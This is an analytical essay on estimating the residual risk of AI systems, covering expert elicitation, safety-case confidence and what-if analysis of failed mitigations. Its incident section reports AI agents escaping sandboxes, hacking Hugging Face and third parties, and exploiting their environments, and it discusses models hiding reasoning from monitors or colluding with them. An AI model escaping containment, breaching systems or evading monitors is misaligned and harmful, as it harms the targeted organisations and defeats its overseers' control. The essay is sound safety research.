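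Developers have mostly published measurements of what a model can do, which is the easiest part of the risk to test. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticize public attempts to estimate AI risk for largely stopping there. They regard a capability score as only an input to a risk model, because it leaves out who would attack, whom they would target, and how much damage would follow. They also find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to neglect how the probabilities of different events depend on each other, which can cause a large error, as the invented example shows.

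Where there are no data, analysts use *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting judgements. In one common form, the Delphi method, experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. They usually give a range as well as a best guess. Analysts can then run a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer picks a value for each input from its range, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible risks.

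The resulting risk estimates can vary widely even when the range for each input looks reasonable. In the invented example, suppose the frequency of attempts and the chance of harm could each be from 0.03 to 0.3, and the chance of the shared failure from 1% to 20%. With every input at its lowest value, the risk is about 0.00003 a year. With every input at its highest, it is about 0.02, roughly 700 times as much. Both extremes are unlikely, and a simulation would show how unlikely. But a developer that reported only 0.00069 would leave out most of what it knew about its uncertainty.

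### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made one of the most detailed attempts so far to produce such numbers for AI. They built nine models, each estimating the expected economic damage per year from a different kind of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. To estimate the probability of success, they divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and estimated the chance of completing each step given success at the one before.

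They first estimated the risk when attackers use little or no AI, based on reports of real attacks and advice from specialists. They then asked how each number would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task from Cybench or BountyBench, two collections of hacking problems. This let them translate test scores into risk, so an analyst can look up a new estimate when models improve.

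Human experts made the estimates for one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The team approached 43 experts and recruited nine. Each had to provide 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, discuss them at a workshop, and then revise them. Because this took so much work, the team also experimented with estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. A human expert checked those answers for implausible values.

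In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the risk. A hypothetical system that could solve all the test problems raised it significantly further. The reasons for the increase varied between models, with AI bringing in more attackers, allowing more attempts, or making attacks more successful or more damaging. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. These comparisons are probably more reliable than the damage figures, because an error that affects every model equally does not change their order.

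The totals were much less certain. For the ransomware risk model, human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the language model did, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts' own estimates also varied more for quantities than for probabilities, perhaps partly because probabilities cannot exceed 1. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was three times lower than the starting figure for attacks without it, which the expert had apparently overlooked.

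Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. Some did and others hardly did, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8 and an average of 0.38. So readers can't assume that an expert who gives a narrow range knows more.

The experts' distribution of total risk had a long upper tail, and at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the mean. A developer could therefore report very different figures from the same simulation, depending on whether it chose the typical outcome or the mean. The mean is usually more relevant for deciding whether a rare disaster is acceptable, because most of the expected damage comes from a few very bad outcomes.

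Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They hope detailed figures will let experts find the particular estimate they disagree about, which is much harder when they disagree only about whether a risk is "high". They also model attackers as having unrestricted access to the AI system, so to calculate the residual risk, a developer would still need to estimate how often its own filter and monitor fail, and whether they fail together.

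Cybercrime is also one of the easier cases because it has a long record of incidents and losses. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there are no relevant historical data for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight. For the sabotage pathways in Anthropic's pilot report, even the first number in the formula, the frequency of serious attempts, would be mostly guesswork.

### Doubts about the argument itself

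These calculations estimate how likely harm is, but a safety case also leaves doubts about whether the argument for that estimate is right. In the invented example, the engineers may have tested the filter only on requests in English, and the developer may accept that gap and release the model anyway. The 0.00069 harmful events a year are then the *residual risk*, and the lack of testing in other languages is a *residual doubt*. That doubt is about the evidence for the filter's 10% failure rate, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

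This distinction is central to Assurance 2.0, a method of writing and checking safety cases developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and then look for defeaters. The developer must resolve each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt before the case is complete. In *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) give the example of a system that can tolerate two faults on a mission. The designers have good reasons to expect no more than two, but a third is still possible. They should estimate how likely a third fault is and how bad it would be, and multiply these estimates to get the risk. They may accept this risk, as long as they do so consciously and record the decision in the safety case.

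When a developer can put a number on a doubt, it should include that number in the residual risk. Suppose the developer in the example thinks there is a 10% chance that attackers will share successful wordings online, which would make the shared failure happen half the time instead of 5% of the time. The risk would then be 0.0051 a year. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 0.00069 + 0.1 × 0.0051, or about 0.0011 a year, which is more than 60% higher than the estimate without the doubt.

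But experts can't put a number on every doubt. Barrett and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 requires developers to assess the risk from the doubts they accept but gives them no method for doing so. They ran into this problem with the seven-day shutdown argument, which includes monitoring for new kinds of attack because nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of. They supposed that a doubt remained about whether staff would detect such an attack within a day. To assess the risk from that doubt, experts would have to estimate how likely the unknown attack was and how much damage it would do, and the argument relies on monitoring because they can't make those estimates.

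Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience in such cases, by arguing that the system and its surroundings could withstand even an unforeseen attack. They also propose a new category, "contextual doubt", for outside events that affect the system's safety but that the developer can't control. Assurance 2.0 already has categories for doubts about the logic of the argument, about the evidence, and about reasoning steps that are valid but don't fit the situation. The new category helps people remember to look for doubts about outside events, but it doesn't give them a way to calculate the risk.

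In a newer report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say that assessors should consider how many instances a residual doubt has, as well as how likely and severe the associated faults would be. In their example, tens of minor warnings from a program that checks software for errors might be acceptable, but hundreds might not be. This works for doubts that an assessor can count, but it is less clear how it would help with a single doubt about an attack that nobody has imagined.

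### How confident should anyone be in the case?

Even if developers can't quantify every doubt, they could try to express their overall confidence in the argument as a probability. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sunshine and add that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20. Similarly, a developer could claim with 95% confidence that a model's risk is below some limit.

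They tried two ways of calculating this confidence for the shutdown argument. One multiplies the confidence in each part. The other adds up the doubts, so that two parts with 90% confidence each leave 20% doubt and 80% confidence. The second method gives a lower limit that holds even if the parts are related. For illustration, they assumed 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the evidence for the three claims, and assigned figures to the reasoning that connected them. Multiplication gave an overall confidence of about 20%, and adding the doubts gave zero. To reach 95% overall by either method, each of the seven parts in this small argument would need about 99.3% confidence, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

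These methods also penalise thoroughness, because adding another claim to an argument can only lower the result. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both methods, no longer recommend them for general use. They now calculate confidence according to how the parts of an argument are related. For example, if a developer's staff and an outside team test the filter in different ways, the second set of tests should increase confidence in the filter even if those tests are imperfect, whereas multiplication would treat them as one more thing that could be wrong.

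The parts still need initial probabilities, and Barrett and colleagues suggest getting them from a Delphi process in which language models play all the experts. They used it to estimate how likely eight known doubts about the cyber safety case were to prove justified. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the doubt that models might scheme and get past the fine-tuning meant to bring out their abilities, was 19%. The answers varied little over ten repetitions, so another organisation could check that it got the same results. But consistent estimates can still be inaccurate. In the ransomware study, the language-model estimators also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, while giving much lower estimates of the risk. For now, Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts, perhaps with help from language models.

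A simpler approach is to count how many of the known defeaters have been resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes this measure, called Baconian probability. A case with ten known defeaters, eight of them resolved, would score 8|10. This is easy to check, but it gives trivial and fatal defeaters the same weight, and a reviewer who stopped looking for defeaters early would produce a better score.

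Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence figures are most useful for comparing arguments and running what-if experiments, and should not be taken as reliable absolute values. The same is probably true of many AI risk estimates. The developer in the example may have little idea whether 0.00069 is right, but can be fairly sure that separating the filter from the monitor would reduce the risk more than improving the filter.

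### "Low" or 0.00069?

Given this much uncertainty, a developer may prefer to call the risk "low" or "very low". Feakins and colleagues observe that most safety cases for AI are qualitative, and they regard qualitative argument as an accepted method. By using a verbal grade, the developer avoids claiming more precision than the evidence can support. The developer can also give reasons for the grade, as Anthropic does in its table of sabotage pathways, so that a reader can disagree with a particular grade without arguing about exact numbers.

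Two directors can agree that a risk is "low" when one means a disaster every hundred years and the other means one every ten thousand. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, the American-backed attack on Cuba in 1961, which failed partly because people read the phrase "fair chance" differently during the planning. Verbal ratings are also hard to add up. If nine pathways each have a "low" risk, nobody can tell whether the total is still low without knowing roughly what number "low" stands for.

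A compromise is to define each word as a range. The British government's National Risk Register does something like this, according to Touzet and colleagues, by placing threats on a grid of likelihood and impact so that readers can compare a pandemic with a cyberattack. But wide ranges can hide large differences in risk. If "low" meant anything between 0.0001 and 0.001 a year, the risk in the invented example would be "low" both with and without the shared cause. A board that saw only the word would not learn that one language model accounted for most of the risk.

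A numerical estimate can also mislead by leaving out doubts that nobody has quantified. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about how the rubber seals in the boosters would behave in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby write that managers relied instead on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. The engineers' concern was a reason to doubt those estimates, but it was easier to leave out because it had no number. The developer in the example could make the same mistake by reporting 0.00069 without mentioning the untested languages.

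An estimate is also misleading if it is more precise than its inputs justify. The inputs could move the result of 0.00069 several hundredfold, so its second digit is meaningless, and "somewhere around one in a thousand a year, and possibly much higher" would be a fairer summary. Barrett and colleagues favour showing decision-makers a curve of possible values, although they acknowledge that their own analysis of the cyber case could not have produced one.

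Multiplying probability by severity stops being useful for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and so would the risk. The risk would then stay infinite however much safer a mitigation made the model. A developer can still estimate the probability of such a harm and report it separately from its severity.

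A developer that has test results or incident records, as it often will for cyber misuse, should give a number and a range, and state which uncertainties the estimate leaves out. For a pathway such as gradual sabotage of safety research, nobody can estimate within a factor of a thousand how often a model would try it, so a qualitative grade with reasons is more honest than a calculated figure.

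## Deciding whether to model mitigations that fail

The estimate of 0.00069 harmful events a year in the invented example relies on a monitor that the engineers have not finished. The developer could keep that estimate and continue building the monitor. It could also calculate the risk without the monitor, or with a worse one, and show the board those figures too. This takes time and makes the plan look weaker, so the developer needs a reason to do it. Several safeguards failed at leading AI companies in 2026, and how they failed is relevant to whether the extra work is worthwhile.

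### Six ways to lose a mitigation

The developer may never build the monitor, because the money goes elsewhere or the engineers can't make one good enough. The filter then has to stop attacks alone. Including the shared failure, it fails 14.5% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), so the risk is 0.00145 harmful events a year, about twice the original estimate.

The monitor may also arrive late. If it starts three months after release, the model spends a quarter of its first year at the higher rate, and the risk for that year is about 0.00088. A developer can avoid the extra risk by waiting. OpenAI waited in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest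 models it meant to release. It kept a significant number of other jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure environments.

A monitor that starts on time may still work less well than it did in tests. If it misses 40% of attacks instead of 20%, the risk is about 0.00088, the same as with the late monitor. But waiting won't fix this problem, and the developer may not notice it because a missed attack raises no alert. Engineers often write tests around failures they have already seen. A central research question in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* is how well results from such tests carry over to unfamiliar situations. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, though not always as expected. In one OpenAI study, models that reasoned a lot about how graders would score them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better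 test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were informative even though their absolute results didn't match real use.

Some mitigations fail because a person or an AI system searches for a way round them. Past tests are less reassuring for these failures than for ones that happen by chance, because an attacker who finds a gap can use it again and tell others. A sandbox that held in 999 out of 1,000 attempts may fail in all of the next 1,000 once the successful method has spread.

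A company may also switch a mitigation off on purpose, perhaps to see what a model can do without restrictions, or to save money. The saving can be large. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it covers.

Finally, one event can remove several mitigations at once, as when the same wording gets past both the filter and the monitor. The shared cause can also be a management decision, since an activity that a manager judges low-risk may get none of the protections the company uses elsewhere.

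### What failed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but they got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

The main protection was the sandbox, which OpenAI had tested and validated, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A record of mitigations could therefore have marked it as demonstrated, but the agents defeated it through previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the other safeguards to measure what the models could do. It also had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations because it had concentrated them on training runs and on models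 its employees used, which it considered the riskiest activities. That judgement about risk left the evaluations without a working second layer of protection.

The models' own alignment was a weak layer too. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI later found that the rate at which models compromised infrastructure in the same kind of evaluation could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. An estimate of that rate based on the public product would have been far too low for the July tests.

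The timeline below combines the accounts of OpenAI and The Next Web.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet from the sandbox | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July response did not grasp how serious it was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents | Testing continued |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team made repairs and testing resumed |
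| 8 July | Agents regained internet access | Testing continued |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Testing continued |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert that stopped the tests came eight days after the break-in and nearly eight weeks after agents first reached the internet. By then, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack, on 16 July. OpenAI had three earlier chances to understand the problem, in May, June and early July, but each time testing continued or soon resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

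Much of this chronology depends on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, carried out an independent inquiry. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and June and the alert on 19 July fall outside that period.

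Anthropic also had trouble with its test environments. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic had relied on the tests being set up correctly. If the set-up is wrong, there may be no barrier for the model to defeat, and a what-if case about a clever escape would miss the problem.

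In OpenAI's next escape, in September, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated, but this time the monitors were running. Business Today reports that they flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The isolation had failed again, two months after OpenAI began strengthening it, but monitoring provided a second layer of protection and caught the failure during the run.

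### What a replay can test

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company expanded after July. Detectors that use little compute scan a model's internal activity for worrying patterns and pass suspicious cases to a second model, which reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. An investigating agent can then examine the full history, and the most serious alerts go to people. OpenAI tested this system on the recorded behaviour from the July attack. It would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

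This is useful evidence that the agents' behaviour contained signs a monitor could recognise, and that leaving the monitors off during the evaluations mattered a great deal. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the technical report, agrees that reasonable monitoring, including the kind OpenAI routinely applies to its customers' traffic, would have caught the attack.

But OpenAI knew what it was looking for. When it ran a similar test in August, it wrote that it had used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at catching the behaviour in the incident. The October monitors are newer and have probably kept those improvements. Such a test is worth doing because it can show that the monitors now catch that behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they would catch a different kind.

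One success is also weak evidence of how often a monitor fails. A monitor that missed 95% of attacks would have a 5% chance of catching any one of them, so a single catch can't rule out even that miss rate at the usual 95% confidence. Counting the September escape as a second, independent catch lowers the upper limit on the miss rate only to about 78%. Even that limit is too low, because the count can't include escapes that nobody noticed.

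A replay tests whether an alert would have gone out, but not what people would have done about it. According to the Tribune, OpenAI believes the warning would have given responders time to interrupt the agents. But when an alert did go out in June, the evaluation continued. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Whether they do may depend on how many false alarms they have seen that week, and a replay of a real attack can't measure that. The recorded agents also couldn't respond to the monitors, whereas a live model that noticed them might hide its reasoning.

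Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, points out that nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the result. The site also reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic that the first detectors pass as harmless to the next layer, because the company is still assessing whether those detectors can recognise new kinds of misalignment. OpenAI also audits ordinary internal traffic and has red-teamers attack the system.

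The September incident is better evidence than the replay in one respect, because it tested the alert and the human response together on a real escape. In a safety case, the developer could cite the replay to show that the monitor would probably catch a repeat of July. The developer would need other tests to claim that the monitor would catch anything very different.

### Why work out the failures at all?

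The strongest practical reason to model failure is that it shows what a reassuring conclusion depends on, and sometimes a remedy is readily available. Suppose that in June somebody at OpenAI had asked what would happen if agents escaped from the sandbox during an evaluation. Without having to guess how the agents would escape, they would have found that the monitors the company trusted elsewhere were not running there, and they could have proposed switching them on.

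The question was not far-fetched at the time, although it is easier to think of in hindsight. The Stack, citing the Financial Times, reported that earlier testing had led to warnings that OpenAI's training approach could cause a breakaway hacking incident. In April, according to KQED, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had escaped a sealed-off system after a researcher dared it to try. OpenAI's staff had seen an escape in May.

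Ten mitigations that each either work or fail give 1,023 combinations in which at least one fails, and partial failures add more. Most of these combinations need no separate analysis, because failures with different causes often have the same effect. For example, an agent outside the sandbox poses much the same problem whether it found a flaw in the sandbox or somebody misconfigured it, so one what-if case can cover both.

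Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, similarly advises planners to consider the first few branches, where most of the probability lies, and not to worry much about branches of branches. Grouping failures by effect still has limits. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, which made them more capable together than any one of them alone. A what-if case about a single escaped agent would have underestimated them. A list of scenarios written in June might well have left out the collaboration too, and one of the independent investigators titled her essay about the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

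Modelling a failure also lets people prepare for it. Before July, OpenAI staff noticed warning signs, but the company has since acknowledged weaknesses in how it responded to them and passed them on. Writing a what-if case for an escape would have led OpenAI to ask who could stop an evaluation and how quickly. It now has clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

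Dickens wants companies to publish this kind of preparation. He counts eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, including that AI improves without sudden jumps and that there will be enough time to develop mitigations once stronger abilities appear. If any of the eight is false, he argues, the whole plan fails. If each condition were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all eight hold would be 43%. He would prefer a plan made of several actions that depend on different conditions, so that one can work when another fails. With three such actions, each 70% likely to work, the chance that at least one works is about 97%. If all three depend on the same condition, the chance is still 70%.

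Dickens asks companies to say what they will do if a step in their main plan fails. He also wants governments to require plans for a list of possible futures, such as faster and slower AI progress. He wrote most of the essay a year before publishing it and says he is unsure about companies' current plans, so his count for Google may be out of date. His request is broader than a safety case, which usually covers one system and one decision. But the two belong together, because a what-if case without a plan gives the board a higher risk estimate and no way to respond to it.

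Modelling failure takes attention away from making the mitigation work. The engineers who understand the monitor well enough to describe its failures are usually the ones building it, so writing a long list of possible disasters could delay the release of the monitor that would prevent them. The developer can limit this distraction by analysing only the few failures that might change a decision. Some of the analysis is also part of building a good monitor, since an engineer who asks what happens when the monitor crashes may decide to make the model stop too.

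The commentary on OpenAI's technical report raises the concern that the company is confusing measures against the symptoms of misalignment with measures that reduce misalignment itself. What-if cases could encourage this confusion by drawing attention to the first kind, because a missing monitor is easier to model than an AI with bad intentions. A developer could partly correct for this by including a case in which the AI's alignment is worse than tests suggest.

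A what-if case might become an excuse for not delivering the mitigation. A manager who learns that the risk is only about twice as high without the monitor may ask why the company should pay for it. That is a fair question in the invented example, where the monitor adds little partly because it shares a weakness with the filter, and the money might be better spent on making the two more independent. A developer would be less justified in releasing the model without the monitor and then pointing out that it had disclosed the higher figure. The remedy is to decide in advance what happens if the monitor isn't ready. Leaving out the calculation wouldn't oblige anyone to deliver the monitor either, and companies can drop promises for other reasons, as Anthropic did when it removed its policy's commitment to plan for a pause.

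### When no adequate mitigation exists

So far, the engineers could build the monitor if they had enough time. This may not be true for more capable models. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, lists questions that a company's risk framework should try to answer, including "What is the chance we cannot provide adequate mitigation?" The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from superintelligent AI, published the essay in a series in which authors give their own views.

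The three authors reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They found that none had a process for estimating the probability of harm before and after mitigation, and criticise the companies for leaving out scenarios in which safeguards fail silently. Their example is DeepMind's plan to have automated monitors read a model's reasoning. They argue that the model might outwit a less capable monitor, and that a monitor that is a copy of the model might collude with it. They ask how likely DeepMind is to miss the point when this monitoring is no longer good enough.

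The newest of these frameworks dates from March 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced the December 2023 version of its document. OpenAI now explicitly plans for one layer to fail, with others behind it. The authors also start from the view that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, and they predict that honest estimates would show mitigations to be unreliable. Their question is still useful to someone who rejects both beliefs, because the answer affects what a developer should do.

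In the invented example, there is a 20% chance that the monitor won't be working on the day of release. Suppose this is made up of a 15% chance that it is only late and a 5% chance that the engineers can't build one that works well enough. Delaying the release by three months might remove most of the 15% but none of the 5%. To address the 5%, the board would have to use a different mitigation, limit the release further or not release the model at all. If the board sees only the 20% figure, it could wrongly conclude that more time would solve the whole problem.

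Collman and colleagues argue that sound engineering requires a number such as the 5%, even if it is a guess, because others can then criticise it and the developer can update it. Their argument is persuasive for a delay, which managers can compare with past projects. It is weaker for the chance that nobody can ever build a good enough monitor, because two competent engineers' estimates might differ by a factor of ten, with no way to settle which is right.

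Records of past failures help only a little. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a METR report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The report drew on internal models and information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. To calculate a failure rate, an analyst would also need to know which safeguards were active, which METR wants future investigations to establish, and how many times agents could have misbehaved.

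A what-if case avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't require the probability of the failure it assumes. The developer can calculate that the risk with no monitor is 0.00145 without knowing whether the chance of having no monitor is 5% or 50%. The developer needs that probability only to combine the possibilities into one figure for the base case.

### Which failures belong in the base case?

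In the invented example, the base case should include the one-in-five chance of having no monitor. This gives 0.8 × 0.00069 + 0.2 × 0.00145, or about 0.00084 harmful events a year, which is about a fifth higher than the estimate that assumes the monitor is there. Putting the missing monitor only in a what-if case would leave a known and fairly likely problem out of the figure the board relies on.

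The missing monitor can still have a what-if case of its own, as long as nobody adds the two figures together.

Rare failures with much worse consequences also need a separate case. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a thief copies the invented model and lets others run it with neither the filter nor the monitor. If attempts are no more frequent than before, the risk in that situation is 0.01 a year, about 12 times the base case. Including this situation at its 1% probability raises the base case only from 0.00084 to about 0.00093. A board that saw only the new total could not tell that one unlikely event would raise the risk so much.

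For other failures, such as an attacker finding an entirely new way past the monitor, no one can defend a probability estimate. The developer can model the effect of such a failure in a what-if case and state that the base case excludes it. Without that statement, readers will reasonably assume the base case covers everything.

Deliberate withdrawal is different again because the developer controls it, so it would be odd for a company to report a 10% chance that it will switch off its own monitor. If it has already decided to do so for certain tests, as OpenAI did when it reduced safeguards in July, the base case for those tests has to assume that the safeguards are off. If it intends to keep the monitor running, it can make that a condition of the safety case and use a what-if case to show what would follow if it switched the monitor off.

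A failure can also change categories as evidence comes in. Before May 2026, OpenAI might have defended treating a sandbox escape as an unlikely event that needed only a separate case. By the end of September, its agents had escaped in May, July and September, and it had paused another unreleased model that got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub. OpenAI has since strengthened its sandboxes, but until it can show that the changes work, a base case for similar tests should include a substantial chance that the agents get out.

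## Choosing and calculating the what-if cases

A developer that picks its what-if cases by imagination may miss the most important failure and can easily favour failures its design survives. A fixed procedure reduces both problems. The developer lists every mitigation it takes credit for in the base case. It removes or weakens each one in turn, then removes groups that could plausibly fail together, recalculating the risk each time. It ranks the results and stops according to a rule it wrote down before starting.

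### Removing one mitigation at a time

The record of mitigations supplies most of the list, but some mitigations may already be reflected in the numbers. In the invented example, the developer expects 0.1 serious attempts a year, and it might expect more if it did not check its customers' identities. It estimates that an attempt has a 10% chance of causing harm if nothing stops it. If the engineers measured that on a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, the figure already includes the effect of the refusals. The developer can find such mitigations by asking, for each number in the formula, what would have to stop working to make it worse. Some of the answers will be people, such as the staff who answer the monitor's alerts. They belong on the list too, since Feakins and colleagues suggest that a more capable system is more likely to need a safe organisation around it.

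The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the simplest version of the invented example, where the monitor is running and fails independently of the filter. The base case is then 0.0002 harmful events a year. To remove a mitigation, the developer sets its chance of failure to 1:

- Filter gone: 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.002
- Monitor gone: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001
- Both gone: 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.01

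The expected time between harmful events falls from 5,000 years to 500 without the filter, 1,000 without the monitor, and 100 without either. The safety case should also calculate the risk without the hidden refusals. If removing them raises the share of attempts that cause harm from 10% to 30%, the risk is 0.0006 a year.

Mitigations often get worse without disappearing, so the developer also has to decide how far to weaken each one. A reasonable starting point is the worst performance consistent with the evidence. Suppose the engineers tried 50 attacks on the monitor and it missed ten. Their best estimate of the miss rate is 20%, but at 95% confidence it could be as high as about 34%. The developer might raise this to 40% to allow for attackers who are better than its testers, which doubles the risk to 0.0004.

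Next, the developer chooses groups of mitigations that could fail together. Ten mitigations form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, too many to study properly. The developer can find the plausible groups by listing what each mitigation needs to work, such as a piece of software, a supplier, a budget or a person on call. Mitigations that share a need form a group. Anthropic found its file-permissions issue in roughly this way, when the arguments for several pathways turned out to depend on it. In the invented example, the filter and the monitor both depend on the small language model, so the developer should study the case without either.

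The table gives the results for the simple version and for the version in which a shared weakness defeats both mitigations in 5% of attempts.

| What-if case (invented example) | Harmful events a year, independent failures | Times the base case | Harmful events a year, 5% shared failure | Times the base case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.00069 | 1 |
| Monitor misses 40% of attacks | 0.0004 | 2 | 0.00088 | 1.3 |
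| Monitor gone | 0.001 | 5 | 0.00145 | 2.1 |
| Filter gone | 0.002 | 10 | 0.0024 | 3.5 |
| Filter and monitor gone | 0.01 | 50 | 0.01 | 14.5 |

If the developer looks only at break-ins, the filter ranks first, but adding up all the pathways can change the order. Suppose that on a second pathway the model deletes customers' data by mistake, with harm of similar severity. The filter doesn't help because nobody has made a dangerous request, but the monitor catches 95% of these mistakes, which cuts the pathway's risk from 0.002 to 0.0001 a year. Across both pathways, losing the filter raises the total risk from 0.0003 to 0.0021, a factor of seven, and losing the monitor raises it to 0.003, a factor of ten.

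The last step is deciding when to stop adding cases. One workable rule is to remove each mitigation on its own and each group with a known shared cause, and then to add a further combination only if it would at least double the highest risk found so far. On the break-in pathway, the highest risk so far is 0.01, with the filter and the monitor gone. Losing the refusals as well would raise it to 0.03, so the developer would add that case too. A thief could cause this by copying the model and retraining it to stop refusing. After that, the developer has no mitigations left to remove. The multiplication takes minutes, and most of the work is checking whether the other numbers still hold once a mitigation is gone. That work is tedious, and a developer that chose its stopping rule partway through the analysis could stop just before an embarrassing case.

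### What the ratio measures

Dividing the risk in a what-if case by the risk in the base case shows how much the base case depends on the missing mitigation. Risk analysts call this ratio the *risk achievement worth*. In the simple version of the example, it is 10 for the filter and 5 for the monitor.

When mitigations fail independently, each one's ratio is 1 divided by its failure rate. The filter fails 10% of the time, so its ratio is 10. A better mitigation therefore has a higher ratio. If the engineers improved the monitor until it missed only 2% of attacks, the base case would fall to 0.00002, but the risk without the monitor would still be 0.001, so the ratio would rise from 5 to 50. The monitor would still be worth improving, but the lower base-case figure would be a worse guide to what happens if the monitor is late, and the developer would need stronger evidence that the monitor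 will be in place.

The ratio does not include the chance of losing the mitigation. The filter's 10% failure rate is the chance that it misses an attack while it is running, but in the what-if case it is not running. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the filter will be missing for the year and one chance in five that the monitor will be. The possible loss of the filter then adds 0.001 × (0.002 − 0.0002), or about 0.000002 harmful events a year. The possible loss of the monitor adds 0.2 × (0.001 − 0.0002), or 0.00016, almost 90 times as much, although the monitor's ratio is half the filter's. A team can use the ratio to decide which mitigation to test hardest, but it also needs the chance of delay to decide whether to hire another engineer to finish the monitor on time.

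A low ratio does not always mean low risk either. With the shared weakness, no risk in the table is lower than in the simple version, and most are higher, yet every ratio above 1 falls. The monitor's ratio drops from 5 to 2.1 because a monitor that often misses the same attacks as the filter does not add much protection. A more pessimistic base case also lowers the ratio. If the base case includes the one-in-five chance of having no monitor, its risk rises to 0.00084 and the monitor's ratio drops to 1.7, although the risk without the monitor is still 0.00145. A developer could make its system look robust by quoting the ratio without the risk.

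A second measure, the *risk reduction worth*, divides the base-case risk by the risk that would remain if a component never failed. In the version with the shared weakness, eliminating either the filter's own failures or the monitor's own failures would cut the risk by a factor of only 1.4, while eliminating the shared weakness would cut it by a factor of about 3.5. The developer can use the first measure to find what it most needs to protect, and the second to find what it would gain most from improving.

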